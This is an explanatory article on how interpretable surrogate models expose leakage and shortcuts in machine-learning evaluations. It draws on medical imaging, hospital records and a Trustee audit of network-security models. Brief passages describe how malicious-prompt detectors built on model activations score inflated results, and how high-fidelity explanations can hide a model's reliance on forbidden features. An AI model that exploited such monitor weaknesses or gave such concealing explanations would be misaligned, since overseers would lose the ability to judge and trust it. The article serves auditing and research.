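# Can interpretable surrogates expose the leakage and shortcuts that inflate safety results?

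## What are leakage, shortcuts and interpretable surrogates?

Researchers measure a machine learning model's performance by fitting it to one set of examples and then checking how often it is right on others. Leakage and shortcuts can both make that score too high. Leakage occurs when the data contain information that nobody would legitimately have when using the model. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in those data but not elsewhere. An interpretable surrogate is a model simple enough for a person to read, such as a decision tree with a handful of branches or a regression on six features. Some researchers fit one to find out whether a strong result depends on leakage or a shortcut.

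For example, in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built one in the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive images came from an online repository of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, while their more than 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis, even the style of the marker that shows left and right on the film. A classifier could score 99% on such data by recognising the collection and ignoring the lungs. The network did well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

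### How a test produces its score

The basic precaution is to train the model on one part of the data, the training set, and score it on a test set that was not used in training. When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set once.

Both procedures assume that test cases are as new to the model as real cases will be. A random split often breaks that assumption because it can put records from the same person in both the training and test sets. Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping each person, hospital or source dataset entirely on one side of the split. Testing on a whole source that was absent from training is called group hold-out. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review, reports that Yagis and colleagues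 split one set of brain scans in two ways. Accuracy was 94% when slices from one person's scan could fall on both sides, and 66% when each person stayed on one side. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) advises deciding first what will be new when the model is in use, and splitting on that. Repeating a badly grouped cross-validation many times makes the estimate more stable but does not correct the error.

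Two scores come up constantly. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 means no information and 1 a perfect ranking. F1 applies once the classifier has to commit to yes or no. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real positives that set off an alarm), and it runs from 0 to 1:

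$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of positives that the classifier caught, $FN$ the number it missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms. In a teaching example that Baygin and colleagues constructed, reducing positives from half of the cases to one in twenty lowers a classifier's F1 from 0.79 to 0.56, while its AUC stays at 0.934.

### Leakage and the features that carry it

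As *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) restates Kaufman and colleagues' formal definition, leakage brings in information about the outcome that nobody could legitimately have at the moment of prediction. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what is legitimate. The same variable can be fair in one use and a leak in another, so there is no universal list of forbidden variables.

Some leaks come from mistakes in procedure. Sharma compared five common ones with clean runs on the same splits, across eight datasets. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set raised AUC by 0.015 on average. Including the test labels when choosing features raised it by 0.019. Replacing each category with the average outcome of its members, computed before the split, raised it by 0.024 on average and by nearly 0.1 on one dataset. Including the test set when rescaling the variables made no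 measurable difference.

Other leaks sit in the features themselves, and Sharma's benchmark leaves these out. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats them as a fault of design, independent of how anyone runs the evaluation. Target leakage is the plainest version: a feature encodes the outcome or is a consequence of it. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for machine learning in science, gives the example of a model for predicting sepsis that used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Doctors typically prescribe the antibiotics after diagnosing the sepsis, so the feature stands in for the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, who sort leakage into eight types, cite a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether patients took drugs for hypertension. No amount of careful splitting helps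 here, because the feature is just as revealing in the test set as in the training set. Somebody who knows the field has to notice it. (The vocabulary is not settled, either. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) calls this "feature-to-target leakage" and reserves "target leakage" for something else.)

An identifier feature reveals which person, machine, site or dataset a record came from. It can be a column in a table, such as a patient number, or an unintended pattern spread through an image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. The network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital.

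That is a problem because the hospitals' patients differed. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, against 1.2% of the NIH's, and ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the probability that a random pneumonia image ranks above a random image without pneumonia, with ties counting as half. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others, so in about 73% of such pairs the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, which gives the correct ranking. In about 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and tie. Adding half of these ties to the correctly ranked pairs gives about 0.86.

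A pneumonia network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Much of the combined score seems to have come from telling the two hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues tested this by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed tenfold, its score at those hospitals rose but its Indiana score did not.

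### Shortcuts, and where they part from leaks

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation between a feature and the label spurious if the feature isn't relevant to the task as its designers intend it. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a feature. The survey's example is sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. A model could use water in the background as a shortcut, which accompanies waterbirds in the real world as well as in the photographs but doesn't make a bird a waterbird. It could also use a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures by an accident of how they were collected. If the task were instead to classify birds by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature rather than the bird.

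Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no agreed formal definition of "shortcut" and describe three in use: a feature that works on data like the training data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break. The first is the most practical for auditing. Under this definition, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but not where the model is meant to work. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the data and the intended use, not on whether a particular model relies on it.

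A leak makes the test invalid, so the sepsis model's score did not estimate how well anyone could predict sepsis before the diagnosis. A shortcut can be a real, correctly measured regularity that stops holding when the model is used elsewhere. An ordinary random split cannot reveal it because the shortcut is equally present in the training and test data, as *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points out for fake news and sarcasm detection.

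| Cue | Available when the model is in use? | Does it still predict the label there? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic prescription, for predicting sepsis | No, it comes after the diagnosis | Does not arise | Target leakage |
| Signs of a patient's identity, with other scans of that patient in training | Yes, but a new patient has no scans in training | No | Leakage through an identifier feature |
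| Hospital that took the X-ray | Yes | Not at a new hospital | Identifier feature and shortcut; also leakage if the claim is about new hospitals |
| Water behind the bird | Yes | Usually, but not for a landbird by a lake | Shortcut |

The hospital row shows how the categories overlap. If the claim is about future patients at the same two hospitals in the same proportions, the model can fairly use the hospital as a predictor. If the claim is about hospitals in general, the test set does not represent that population, and Kapoor and Narayanan count the mismatch as leakage. They reserve "lack of generalization" for applying a result to another, similar population. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* also classifies such cases as leakage, but concedes that one could equally say the model learned the wrong thing. The label matters little as long as the researchers state where the model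 is supposed to work.

### Two things called surrogates

People use "surrogate" for two different procedures. In the first, a researcher feeds inputs to a black box (a trained model that nobody can read), records its outputs and fits a readable model to reproduce them. This is called rule extraction when the readable model is a decision tree or a list of if-then rules. The procedure doesn't require the true labels. If the resulting tree splits on the hospital and has high fidelity, meaning that its outputs closely match those of the black box, that is evidence that the black box relies on the hospital too.

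The other procedure fits a model directly to the true labels, without using the black box, from features that are readable or deliberately restricted. If the model predicts well, the labels are predictable from those features, whether or not any other model uses them. The result is therefore evidence about the dataset. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to VSI-Bench, a set of questions about visual scenes, using a random forest (a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined) that had no access to the images. For questions about an object's size, the forest relied almost entirely on one feature, the average size of that category of object. Dishwashers, for example, vary so little in size that the average is a good estimate without the image.

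A classifier that lacks the information the task requires, as this one lacked the images, is a partial-input baseline. Any score above chance points to a cue in the data. The baseline does not have to be readable. Brown and colleagues also trained a language model on the text of VSI-Bench's questions and answer options, and it scored 17.9 points higher on held-out questions than it had without training. This gain measures how much the text helps a model predict the answers, but it doesn't identify the cue. Large models can also draw on knowledge they already have. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark, without the pictures. Training the smaller language model on MMMU's text added almost nothing, so Brown and colleagues attributed GPT-4o's score mostly to prior knowledge.

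A dataset can contain a shortcut that a model trained on it does not use, so showing that a model relies on a shortcut requires evidence about the model itself. In the COVID data, source and diagnosis coincide exactly, so a one-line rule based on the source would predict every label. That is a fact about the dataset, so DeGrave and colleagues had to experiment on their own network to show that it used cues to the source. They swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative images, and the predicted odds of COVID moved with the marker, by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

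### What counts as a safety result

A safety result is evidence that an AI system is truthful or safe, or that a detector catches attacks or harmful behaviour. For instance, the TruthfulQA benchmark tests whether language models repeat common human falsehoods, and its two-choice version pairs a true answer with a false one for each of 790 questions. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) fitted a regression to six features of the answer text, including its length and number of negations. Without using the questions, the regression separated true from false answers with an accuracy of 0.689, where guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC of 0.715. This is evidence about the benchmark, and it does not show whether any language model's score is due to the wording.

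*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to flag malicious prompts. Six of its datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier that recognises one of those eleven datasets can infer the label, much as in the COVID case. The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation but 0.912 when whole datasets were held out one at a time. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. In medicine, the comparable results are those used to show that a diagnostic model is fit to use on patients, such as the pneumonia network's AUC of 0.931, which fell to 0.815 in Indiana.

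Fomin and Zech both measured the inflation by testing on data from other sources. This requires suitable outside data, and the drop in score does not by itself identify the cue. A readable surrogate might identify the cue from the data already in hand. Two open questions are whether surrogates can reveal such flaws at all and how often they do so when a flaw is present.

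## How is a surrogate built, and how does it show a leak?

Rule extraction needs only the black box's outputs, so it works on a neural network, a random forest or any other model that returns predictions. In *Explanation & Interpretability*, a lecture on readable models, Caruana (2020) recommends explaining a black box from the outside when the training data is unavailable, when someone else trained the model, or when the task requires a particular kind of black box.

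### Extracting a tree with Trustee

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a rule-extraction tool for inspecting models that classify network traffic. Trustee takes a black-box model and a dataset, normally the model's training data, and returns a small decision tree.

The obvious way to imitate a model is to label the data with its outputs and grow one tree until it gets every record right. That tree would have perfect fidelity on those records. It could also have thousands of nodes, and many of its branches would reflect accidents of the sample rather than anything the black box does. Trustee therefore grows many trees on parts of the data and discards nearly all of them:

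1. Run every record through the black box and use its output as the label.
2. Draw a random subsample of *M* records and split it into a training part and a test part. Grow a tree on the training part with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly picks the feature and threshold that best separate the labels.
3. Find the records in the test part where the tree and the black box disagree. Add them to the pool again, labelled with the black box's output, so that later subsamples are more likely to include them.
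4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *N* times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune that tree to the *k* branches that cover the most records.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 *S* times. Compare the *S* pruned trees in pairs, counting how often two trees give the same output for the same record, and return the tree with the highest average agreement.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with *S* = 10, *N* = 50, *M* = 30% of the dataset and *k* = 10. With these settings, Trustee grows 500 trees, prunes ten of them and returns one. The right values depend on the model and the data. A large *M* risks overfitting, and a small *M* risks underfitting. The choice of *k* depends mainly on how many rules the reader is willing to study. The sample code in Trustee's documentation returns both the unpruned and the pruned tree, so a reader can check what the pruning removed.

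For classifiers, Trustee measures fidelity as the F1 score of the tree's outputs, treating the black box's outputs as the correct answers. For models that output a number, it uses R-squared, the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the tree reproduces.

Jacobs and colleagues tested two of these steps by switching them off. Without the re-adding of misclassified records, small trees came out just as well. For their most complex case, where trees reached 1,491 nodes, re-adding made the tree about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2 to 3%. They also ran Trustee 50 times on the same intrusion detector without the final comparison between trees. Most of the resulting trees agreed closely with the others, but a few averaged only about 80% agreement, and someone who extracts a single tree could get one of those.

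Pruning makes the tree readable. Each branch is an if-then rule, a chain of conditions from the top of the tree to a prediction, and a few rules often cover most of the data. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the many small branches mostly reflect overfitting. That is probably right for a shortcut that determines most predictions. But a leak that determines the predictions for only a few records sits in a small branch, and pruning by coverage can remove it, so an auditor worried about rare cases needs a larger *k*.

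Step 1 also assumes that the black box gives each answer often enough for a tree to learn the difference. A detector that learned only from normal traffic may call nearly every available record normal, which gives the tree too few alarms to learn from. *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction* (Li, Li and colleagues) avoids this problem by dividing the normal records into groups according to the detector's scores. The method then probes outwards from each group until the detector raises an alarm, and turns the boundary into rules.

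### Older methods, and where the queries come from

The idea goes back at least to Trepan, an algorithm in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) that queries a neural network and grows a tree to approximate it. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, grow their tree from invented records. They first fit a probability distribution to the training data. For each new split, they draw fresh records that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that point, and have the black box label them. Deep in an ordinary tree, so few real records may remain that the choice of split is close to guesswork, and the invented records make up for this shortage. Their trees had higher fidelity than CART's in all twelve comparisons, although often by little. Among the classifiers, the largest gain was for a random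 forest on prostate cancer data, where their tree's fidelity was 0.900, compared with 0.818 for CART's.

Both methods require the user to set a maximum tree size in advance. Jacobs and colleagues object that this can stop the algorithm before it finds important rules, and they report low fidelity from both. Trustee grows the tree first and prunes it later. It queries the black box only with records from its starting dataset. This keeps the queries realistic, but if two columns always match in that dataset, they also match in every query.

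### Models that are readable from the start

For a surrogate fitted directly to the true labels, linear regression is the simplest choice, but it gives each feature a single slope, so it cannot show that something odd happens at one particular value. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software, gives each feature a curve instead:

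$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome $y$, $E[y]$ is the probability $p$ of a yes, and $g$ converts it to log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The constant $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_j(x_j)$ is the amount that feature $j$ adds or subtracts when its value is $x_j$. To make a prediction, one reads each feature's contribution off its curve, adds the contributions to the baseline and converts the total back to a probability. Nothing else goes into the prediction, so the curves and the baseline show the whole model. An EBM can also include a few terms $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for pairs of features that matter in combination, and these appear as heat maps.

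The training algorithm builds each curve from many small trees, each using only one feature. It cycles through the features, and each new tree corrects a small part of the remaining error. Because the corrections are so small, the order of the features hardly matters, and no feature gets all the credit just by coming first.

A readable model that predicts much worse than the black box may miss the cue that makes the black box look good. Nori and colleagues compared EBMs with four other methods on five datasets, all at default settings. On an income dataset, the EBM's AUC was 0.928, the same as that of LightGBM, a leading black-box method, and above a random forest's 0.903. On a credit fraud dataset, the EBM reached 0.975, against 0.981 for the best method. So on tables of this kind, a readable model seems to lose little predictive performance. For images or raw text, somebody has to define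 readable features first, because a single pixel or letter means little.

### What a flaw looks like on a curve

Most quantities in nature affect risk gradually, so a sudden jump or a narrow spike in a curve needs an explanation. If two hospitals number their patients in separate blocks and one hospital's patients are much sicker, the curve for patient number will have a step where one block ends and the other begins, even though it should be flat.

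Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found real examples in hospital records. One of their EBMs predicted death in intensive care partly from the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Low values are a bad sign and values around 1,000 are healthy, and the model's curve showed risk falling as the ratio rose. But the curve also dipped sharply at about 323, and there is no medical reason for patients at that value to be safer than those just above or below it.

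The dip came from missing measurements. Clinicians can judge blood oxygen by pinching a fingertip and watching how quickly the colour returns, and if it returns quickly they often skip the full measurement. As a result, 60% of patients had no P/F ratio, and most of them were doing well. Whoever prepared the dataset had filled each gap with the average of the measured values, 323.6, which put a large group of fairly healthy patients at that one number.

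This flaw barely affects the model's accuracy, so a test score would not reveal it. Low risk is the right prediction for most patients at that value. But the flaw endangers the few whose measured ratio really is about 323, because the model treats them as healthy too. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1, which separates these patients from those with no recorded ratio.

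In another dataset, on deaths from pneumonia, the EBM's curve for heart rate revealed a problem with missing data. The curve was flat between 38 and 125 beats per minute and added 0.22 to the risk score there, although that range includes every healthy resting heart rate. Its lowest value, −0.04, was at a heart rate of zero. The dataset had no patients with a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, probably because it was normal, and those entries contained a zero. According to Chen and colleagues, previous users of the data had not noticed the problem.

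Both flaws work like shortcuts. A missing measurement predicts survival in these records because staff skip measurements for patients who look well. If a hospital began to measure everyone, that cue would disappear and the pneumonia model would give healthy people higher risk scores. The model might stay accurate as long as the hospital kept its old habits.

The search for spikes is partly automatic. Filling missing values with a feature's average leaves that average unchanged, so Chen and colleagues know to look for a spike there. Their detector measures how sharply the curve bends at every point, marks roughly the most extreme 5% of points as outliers, and flags the feature if its average falls on one of them. It flagged four of the 13 continuous features in the intensive-care data, including heart rate, where they had not spotted the spike by eye. It flagged none of the features without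 missing values.

This works because the filled-in values are all the same. More sophisticated methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements, and they did worse on the P/F ratio. They gave the healthy, unmeasured patients a range of values that were mostly too low, which pulled down the predicted risk for ill patients with ratios between 0 and 800. This produced no single spike, so Chen and colleagues had to compare curves from several versions of the dataset to see the distortion.

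Tree-based curves also vary by chance, so a reader needs to know which jumps would reappear in a new sample. The usual way to check is to refit the model on many resampled versions of the data, which is slow. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) change the training to average the small trees rather than sum them, and derive a confidence band for each curve. Their proofs assume that the true curve has no abrupt jumps and that the records aren't concentrated at a single value. A column with 60% of its entries at 323.6 violates the second assumption and probably the first, so the bands are only a rough guide for this purpose.

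### What a reader looks for

The most obvious warning sign, in a tree or a set of curves, is that the surrogate predicts well from very few features. If a task seems to require judgement and a tree with two or three splits does it almost perfectly, the data may be leaking the answer. The audit of TruthfulQA with six features of the answer text relied on the same reasoning. Jacobs and colleagues caution that a tiny tree can also mean that the problem is easy and never needed machine learning.

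Those features can be implausible, like a patient number that predicts pneumonia. They can also seem plausible because someone recorded them after the outcome, like the antibiotics in the sepsis model. An extracted tree would very likely put the antibiotics near the top, but it wouldn't show when a doctor prescribed them, so the reader has to know that or look it up. This is why Jacobs and colleagues leave the diagnosis to a human expert. Trustee's report helps by plotting the values of each important feature, so the expert can compare them with what a working network would produce.

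To check for the remaining sign, the auditor deletes the most important feature, retrains the black box, extracts a new tree and repeats. One would expect accuracy to fall as the best predictors are removed. If it hardly changes, the black box is using other features in their place, which Jacobs and colleagues treat as a strong indication of spurious correlations in the data. That seems too strong as a general rule, because sound data also contain redundant features. A fever and a raised white-cell count can both reflect the same infection, and a model may lose little accuracy without one of them. The sign is more worrying when each substitute makes as little sense as the feature it replaced.

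### Why fidelity does not prove reliance

Suppose a surrogate does show a suspicious feature, with high fidelity. It is tempting to conclude that the black box uses that feature. An invented dataset of 1,000 records from two hospitals shows why this doesn't follow:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 450 | 50 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 450 |

A tree with one split, which labels every record from A positive and every record from B negative, classifies 900 of the 1,000 records correctly. Suppose the black box classifies 920 correctly and agrees with the tree on 950. The tree's fidelity, measured as simple agreement, is then 0.95.

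Some of that agreement is expected because both models are usually right. The tree is wrong on 100 records and the black box on 80, so they must agree on at least 820, and they would agree on about 836 if their mistakes were unrelated. They agree on 950, so the black box does seem to use the hospital, or something correlated with it. On the 50 records where they differ, the black box is right 35 times and the tree 15, so the black box also uses some information that the tree lacks.

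Suppose the data also has a scanner column, with one scanner for every record from A and another for every record from B. A tree that splits on the scanner makes exactly the same 1,000 predictions as the tree that splits on the hospital, so its fidelity is also 0.95. CART scores the two splits equally and picks one by its tie-breaking rule, but the black box could be using either column.

None of Trustee's safeguards helps here. The hospital and scanner columns match in every subsample, and the records where the tree disagrees with the black box are the same whichever column the tree uses. The final comparison counts shared outputs, so a tree that splits on hospital and one that splits on scanner agree perfectly. Bastani and colleagues measured stability more strictly, as the share of nodes at which two extracted trees have the same feature and threshold. That share was 0.67 for their diabetes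 model with 20,000 sampled records per split. Such a measure would at least show that two trees had split on different columns.

Unlike a tree, which would show only one of the tied features, an EBM should show both. With the hospital as its only feature, the contribution is about +2.2 for A and −2.2 for B, because $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. When the scanner is added, cycling through the features should divide the credit about evenly, giving each column a step from −1.1 to +1.1. But this even split comes from how the EBM trains, and it would look the same whichever column the black box used.

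The distinction matters, for example, if hospital A replaces its scanner. A black box that depends on the scanner may then start to fail there, while one that depends on the hospital column will perform as before.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove the general point with a similar construction. They take two features that are always equal in the data, one that users would want a model to use and one that they would forbid. The black box uses only the forbidden feature, while the explanation uses only the other and still has perfect fidelity. They also show that an explanation can omit a feature and keep high fidelity whenever the remaining features are enough to reconstruct the omitted one closely.

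A user study tested how explanations affect people's trust in a model that predicted which defendants were too risky to release on bail. The model relied on race and gender, which the law students in the study had said it should not use. Of the participants who saw the model itself, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and cited past jail terms and missed court dates instead. That explanation had a fidelity of 98.2%. Another explanation, with a fidelity of 98.9%, included race and gender, and 10% of those who saw it trusted the model. The groups were small, with 41 people spread over four versions, but the gap in trust is far too large for that to explain it.

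An auditor who runs Trustee can mislead readers by accident, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did on purpose, because the tree may choose arbitrarily between two matching columns. If it splits on a plausible clinical variable that closely tracks the hospital, the reader sees nothing wrong. A surrogate without suspicious features is therefore weak evidence that the black box is sound, and Jacobs and colleagues accept that failing to find a flaw does not make a model trustworthy.

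To find out which column the black box uses, one can take records from hospital A, change only the scanner entry and query the black box again, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on their X-rays. If the outputs change, the black box uses the scanner. If they don't, it may ignore the scanner, or it may use both columns but need only one of them. Jacobs and colleagues ran into this problem with a neural network that detects encrypted VPN traffic. They extracted a tree that used three bytes of each record and matched all the network's decisions on the test data. When they overwrote those three bytes, the network's accuracy stayed the same because it could use other cues in the same records.

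## What did extracted decision trees find in network-security models?

The VPN detector was one of seven published models that Jacobs and colleagues examined with Trustee. All seven had public code and data, and Jacobs and colleagues reported a flaw, or signs of one, in each:

| Model | Task | Fidelity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | Tell VPN traffic from other traffic | 1.00 | Shortcut learning |
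| Random forest | Detect Heartbleed and 12 other attacks | 0.99 | Out-of-distribution failure |
| nPrintML | Detect attacks from packet headers | 0.99 | Spurious correlations |
| Kitsune | Detect the Mirai botnet as unusual traffic | 0.99 | Out-of-distribution failure |
| nPrintML | Identify a machine's operating system | 0.99 | Potential out-of-distribution failure |
| Iisy | Identify the type of a connected device | 0.99 | Likely shortcut learning |
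| Pensieve | Choose the bit rate of streamed video | 0.99 | Potential out-of-distribution failure |

Out-of-distribution failure means that a model breaks down on realistic inputs that differ from its training data.

### A VPN detector that read the file format

The neural network uses the first 784 bytes of a recorded session to classify whether the session used a VPN, which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel. Its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Jacobs and colleagues' copy reached an F1 of 0.955, and the extracted decision tree that matched it had only three splits.

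The tree's first split is on whether byte 49 is at most 17, and understanding it requires knowing the file format. Each file begins with 40 bytes of metadata from the recording software. In the non-VPN files, an Ethernet header containing the hardware addresses of two machines comes next. About 90% of the VPN files have no Ethernet header, so the IP header comes next instead. From byte 40 onwards, the same position therefore holds different header fields in the two classes.

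In most VPN files, byte 49 is the code for the transport protocol, which is 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP. In the non-VPN files, it is the fourth byte of a hardware address, an arbitrary number that is usually above 17. Two of the non-VPN machines had lower values there, 13 and 2. The second split, on byte 43, picks out their traffic, and the third, on byte 47, picks out the few VPN files that landed on the wrong side. These splits reflect how the two sets of files were recorded, not any property of VPN traffic.

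With these bytes altered to look like non-VPN ones, the tree would get every VPN file wrong, but the network did as well as before. Jacobs and colleagues then altered longer stretches:

| Bytes altered | Network's F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

So the tree exposed a real flaw in the data, the misaligned headers, but didn't identify everything the network used. Correcting only the three bytes in the tree would have fixed nothing. Jacobs and colleagues' 2023 slides show one cue that the tree left out. Byte 23 records the link type, which is 1 if an Ethernet header follows and 101 if not. This is much the same information as in byte 49, so a tree that already splits on byte 49 gains little from it. The network was probably using something in the metadata, because F1 fell from 0.856 to 0.734 when Jacobs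 and colleagues also altered bytes 0 to 31, which contain only metadata.

With the first 128 bytes altered, average recall was 0.555, and Jacobs and colleagues compare the network to a coin flip. They conclude that it relied only on shortcuts, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that. The network could have failed because files with 128 random bytes at the front are unlike anything in the training data, even if the other 656 bytes contain something useful. Retraining it without the first 128 bytes would be a better test. Still, the network clearly depended on the headers, and the reported 99.9% is not good evidence that it can recognise VPN traffic.

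### One way of carrying out an attack

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset over five days on a test network, mixing attacks with ordinary traffic. It comes with 78 ready-made features that summarise each flow (the packets that two machines exchange in one connection). Several groups have reported average precision and recall above 99% on it.

One of its attacks is Heartbleed, in which the attacker sends a server a short message but claims that it is long. A vulnerable server replies with a message of the claimed length, filling the rest with whatever is in its memory. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest that detected Heartbleed with an F1 of 1.0, but the test set contained only three Heartbleed flows, compared with as many as 680,000 for another attack.

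The extracted tree had 899 nodes, so it was pruned to three branches. The first split identified Heartbleed by the size of the largest packet the server sent back, with a threshold of about 12,000 bytes, which is a sensible sign of this attack. When that feature was deleted, the total time between the server's packets separated the Heartbleed flows almost as well, but it is a less sensible sign. The total was high because the attacker in these recordings never closed the connection between messages.

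Jacobs and colleagues then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed flows with the same attack tool, but closed each connection after the server had leaked its data. The random forest detected none of them.

The tree alone would not have predicted this result. According to the paper, the largest packet was about as big in the new flows as in the old ones, so the tree's first rule should still have caught them. The forest must have needed other features as well, probably including the timing. (The 2023 slides describe the new flows as similar to benign traffic in both "backward bytes" and timing. If that refers to the total number of bytes, the two accounts are compatible.)

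The flaw also differs from the misaligned VPN headers. There are very few Heartbleed records, and they all show the attack carried out in the same way, but nothing in them accidentally reveals the label.

### Bits that reveal the attacker's machine

nPrintML doesn't use ready-made features. It converts the headers of a flow's first five packets into 4,480 values, one for each bit, with −1 for bits that aren't there. On CIC-IDS-2017, Jacobs and colleagues reproduced its reported F1 of 0.999. The top splits of the extracted tree used bits from the time-to-live field (TTL), a counter in every packet. The sending machine sets it, typically to 64 or 128 depending on the operating system, and each router along the way lowers it by one.

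In this dataset, benign traffic came from machines inside the test network and attacks came from outside. Most attacks came from a computer running Kali Linux, which starts the counter at 64. The distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic, came from Windows 8.1, which starts it at 128. The attack packets had crossed one router before the recording, so their counters were at 63 and 127. If the benign packets had crossed none, the values in binary were:

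| Sender | TTL | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, starting at 64 | 64 | 01000000 |
| Inside, starting at 128 | 128 | 10000000 |
| Kali Linux attacker | 63 | 00111111 |
| Windows 8.1 attacker | 127 | 01111111 |

The third bit from the left of the TTL is 0 for both kinds of inside machine and 1 for both attackers, so it separates benign traffic from attacks. The second bit separates DDoS from the other attacks. The TTL is therefore an identifier feature, and the tree uses these two bits in its first two splits.

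Jacobs and colleagues removed the TTL bits and retrained the model, then did the same with other prominent fields until only the bits for TCP options remained. These are optional connection settings that largely reflect the sender's software. F1 was still 0.990. Because they retrained the model each time, this is firm evidence that almost any part of the header in this data is enough to tell the classes apart. A check that removed one suspicious field and looked for a drop in accuracy would have found almost none.

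They also tested the original model on traffic from their campus, the University of California, Santa Barbara. Suricata, a conventional intrusion detector, supplied the labels. The sample contained about 1,350 flows each of benign traffic, denial-of-service attempts and port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. The model had an average F1 of 0.282 and found none of the denial-of-service attempts and 14% of the port scans.

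Some of that drop would be expected on any new network, and Suricata's labels are imperfect. But Jacobs and colleagues could explain the errors on port scans. Most scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, so every bit of the missing second packet was recorded as −1, and the tree identified port scans by checking for those values. On the campus network, most scanners sent a second packet to reset the connection, so their scans didn't match.

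### How much the seven verdicts are worth

Kitsune learns what normal traffic looks like and scores each packet by how unusual it is. Jacobs and colleagues extracted a tree with two splits, both on the number of packets in a time window, that reproduced Kitsune's scores on a recording of the Mirai botnet with a fidelity of 0.94. When they spaced out the requests that infected devices send to find other devices, Kitsune's scores fell into the range for benign traffic. This supported earlier criticism from Arp and colleagues, who had reviewed 30 computer-security papers and found that a simple boxplot did about as well as Kitsune on this attack.

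The evidence for the remaining three cases is weaker, and the paper calls their flaws only "likely" or "potential". The 2023 slides list the same three without those qualifiers.

Jacobs and colleagues found a flaw in each of the seven models they examined, but this does not establish Trustee's detection rate. They could only study models that they could reproduce, which excludes most of the field, and they call their findings "in no way representative" of it. They also chose the Mirai case because other researchers had already criticised it. Trustee could perform quite differently on models that nobody suspects.

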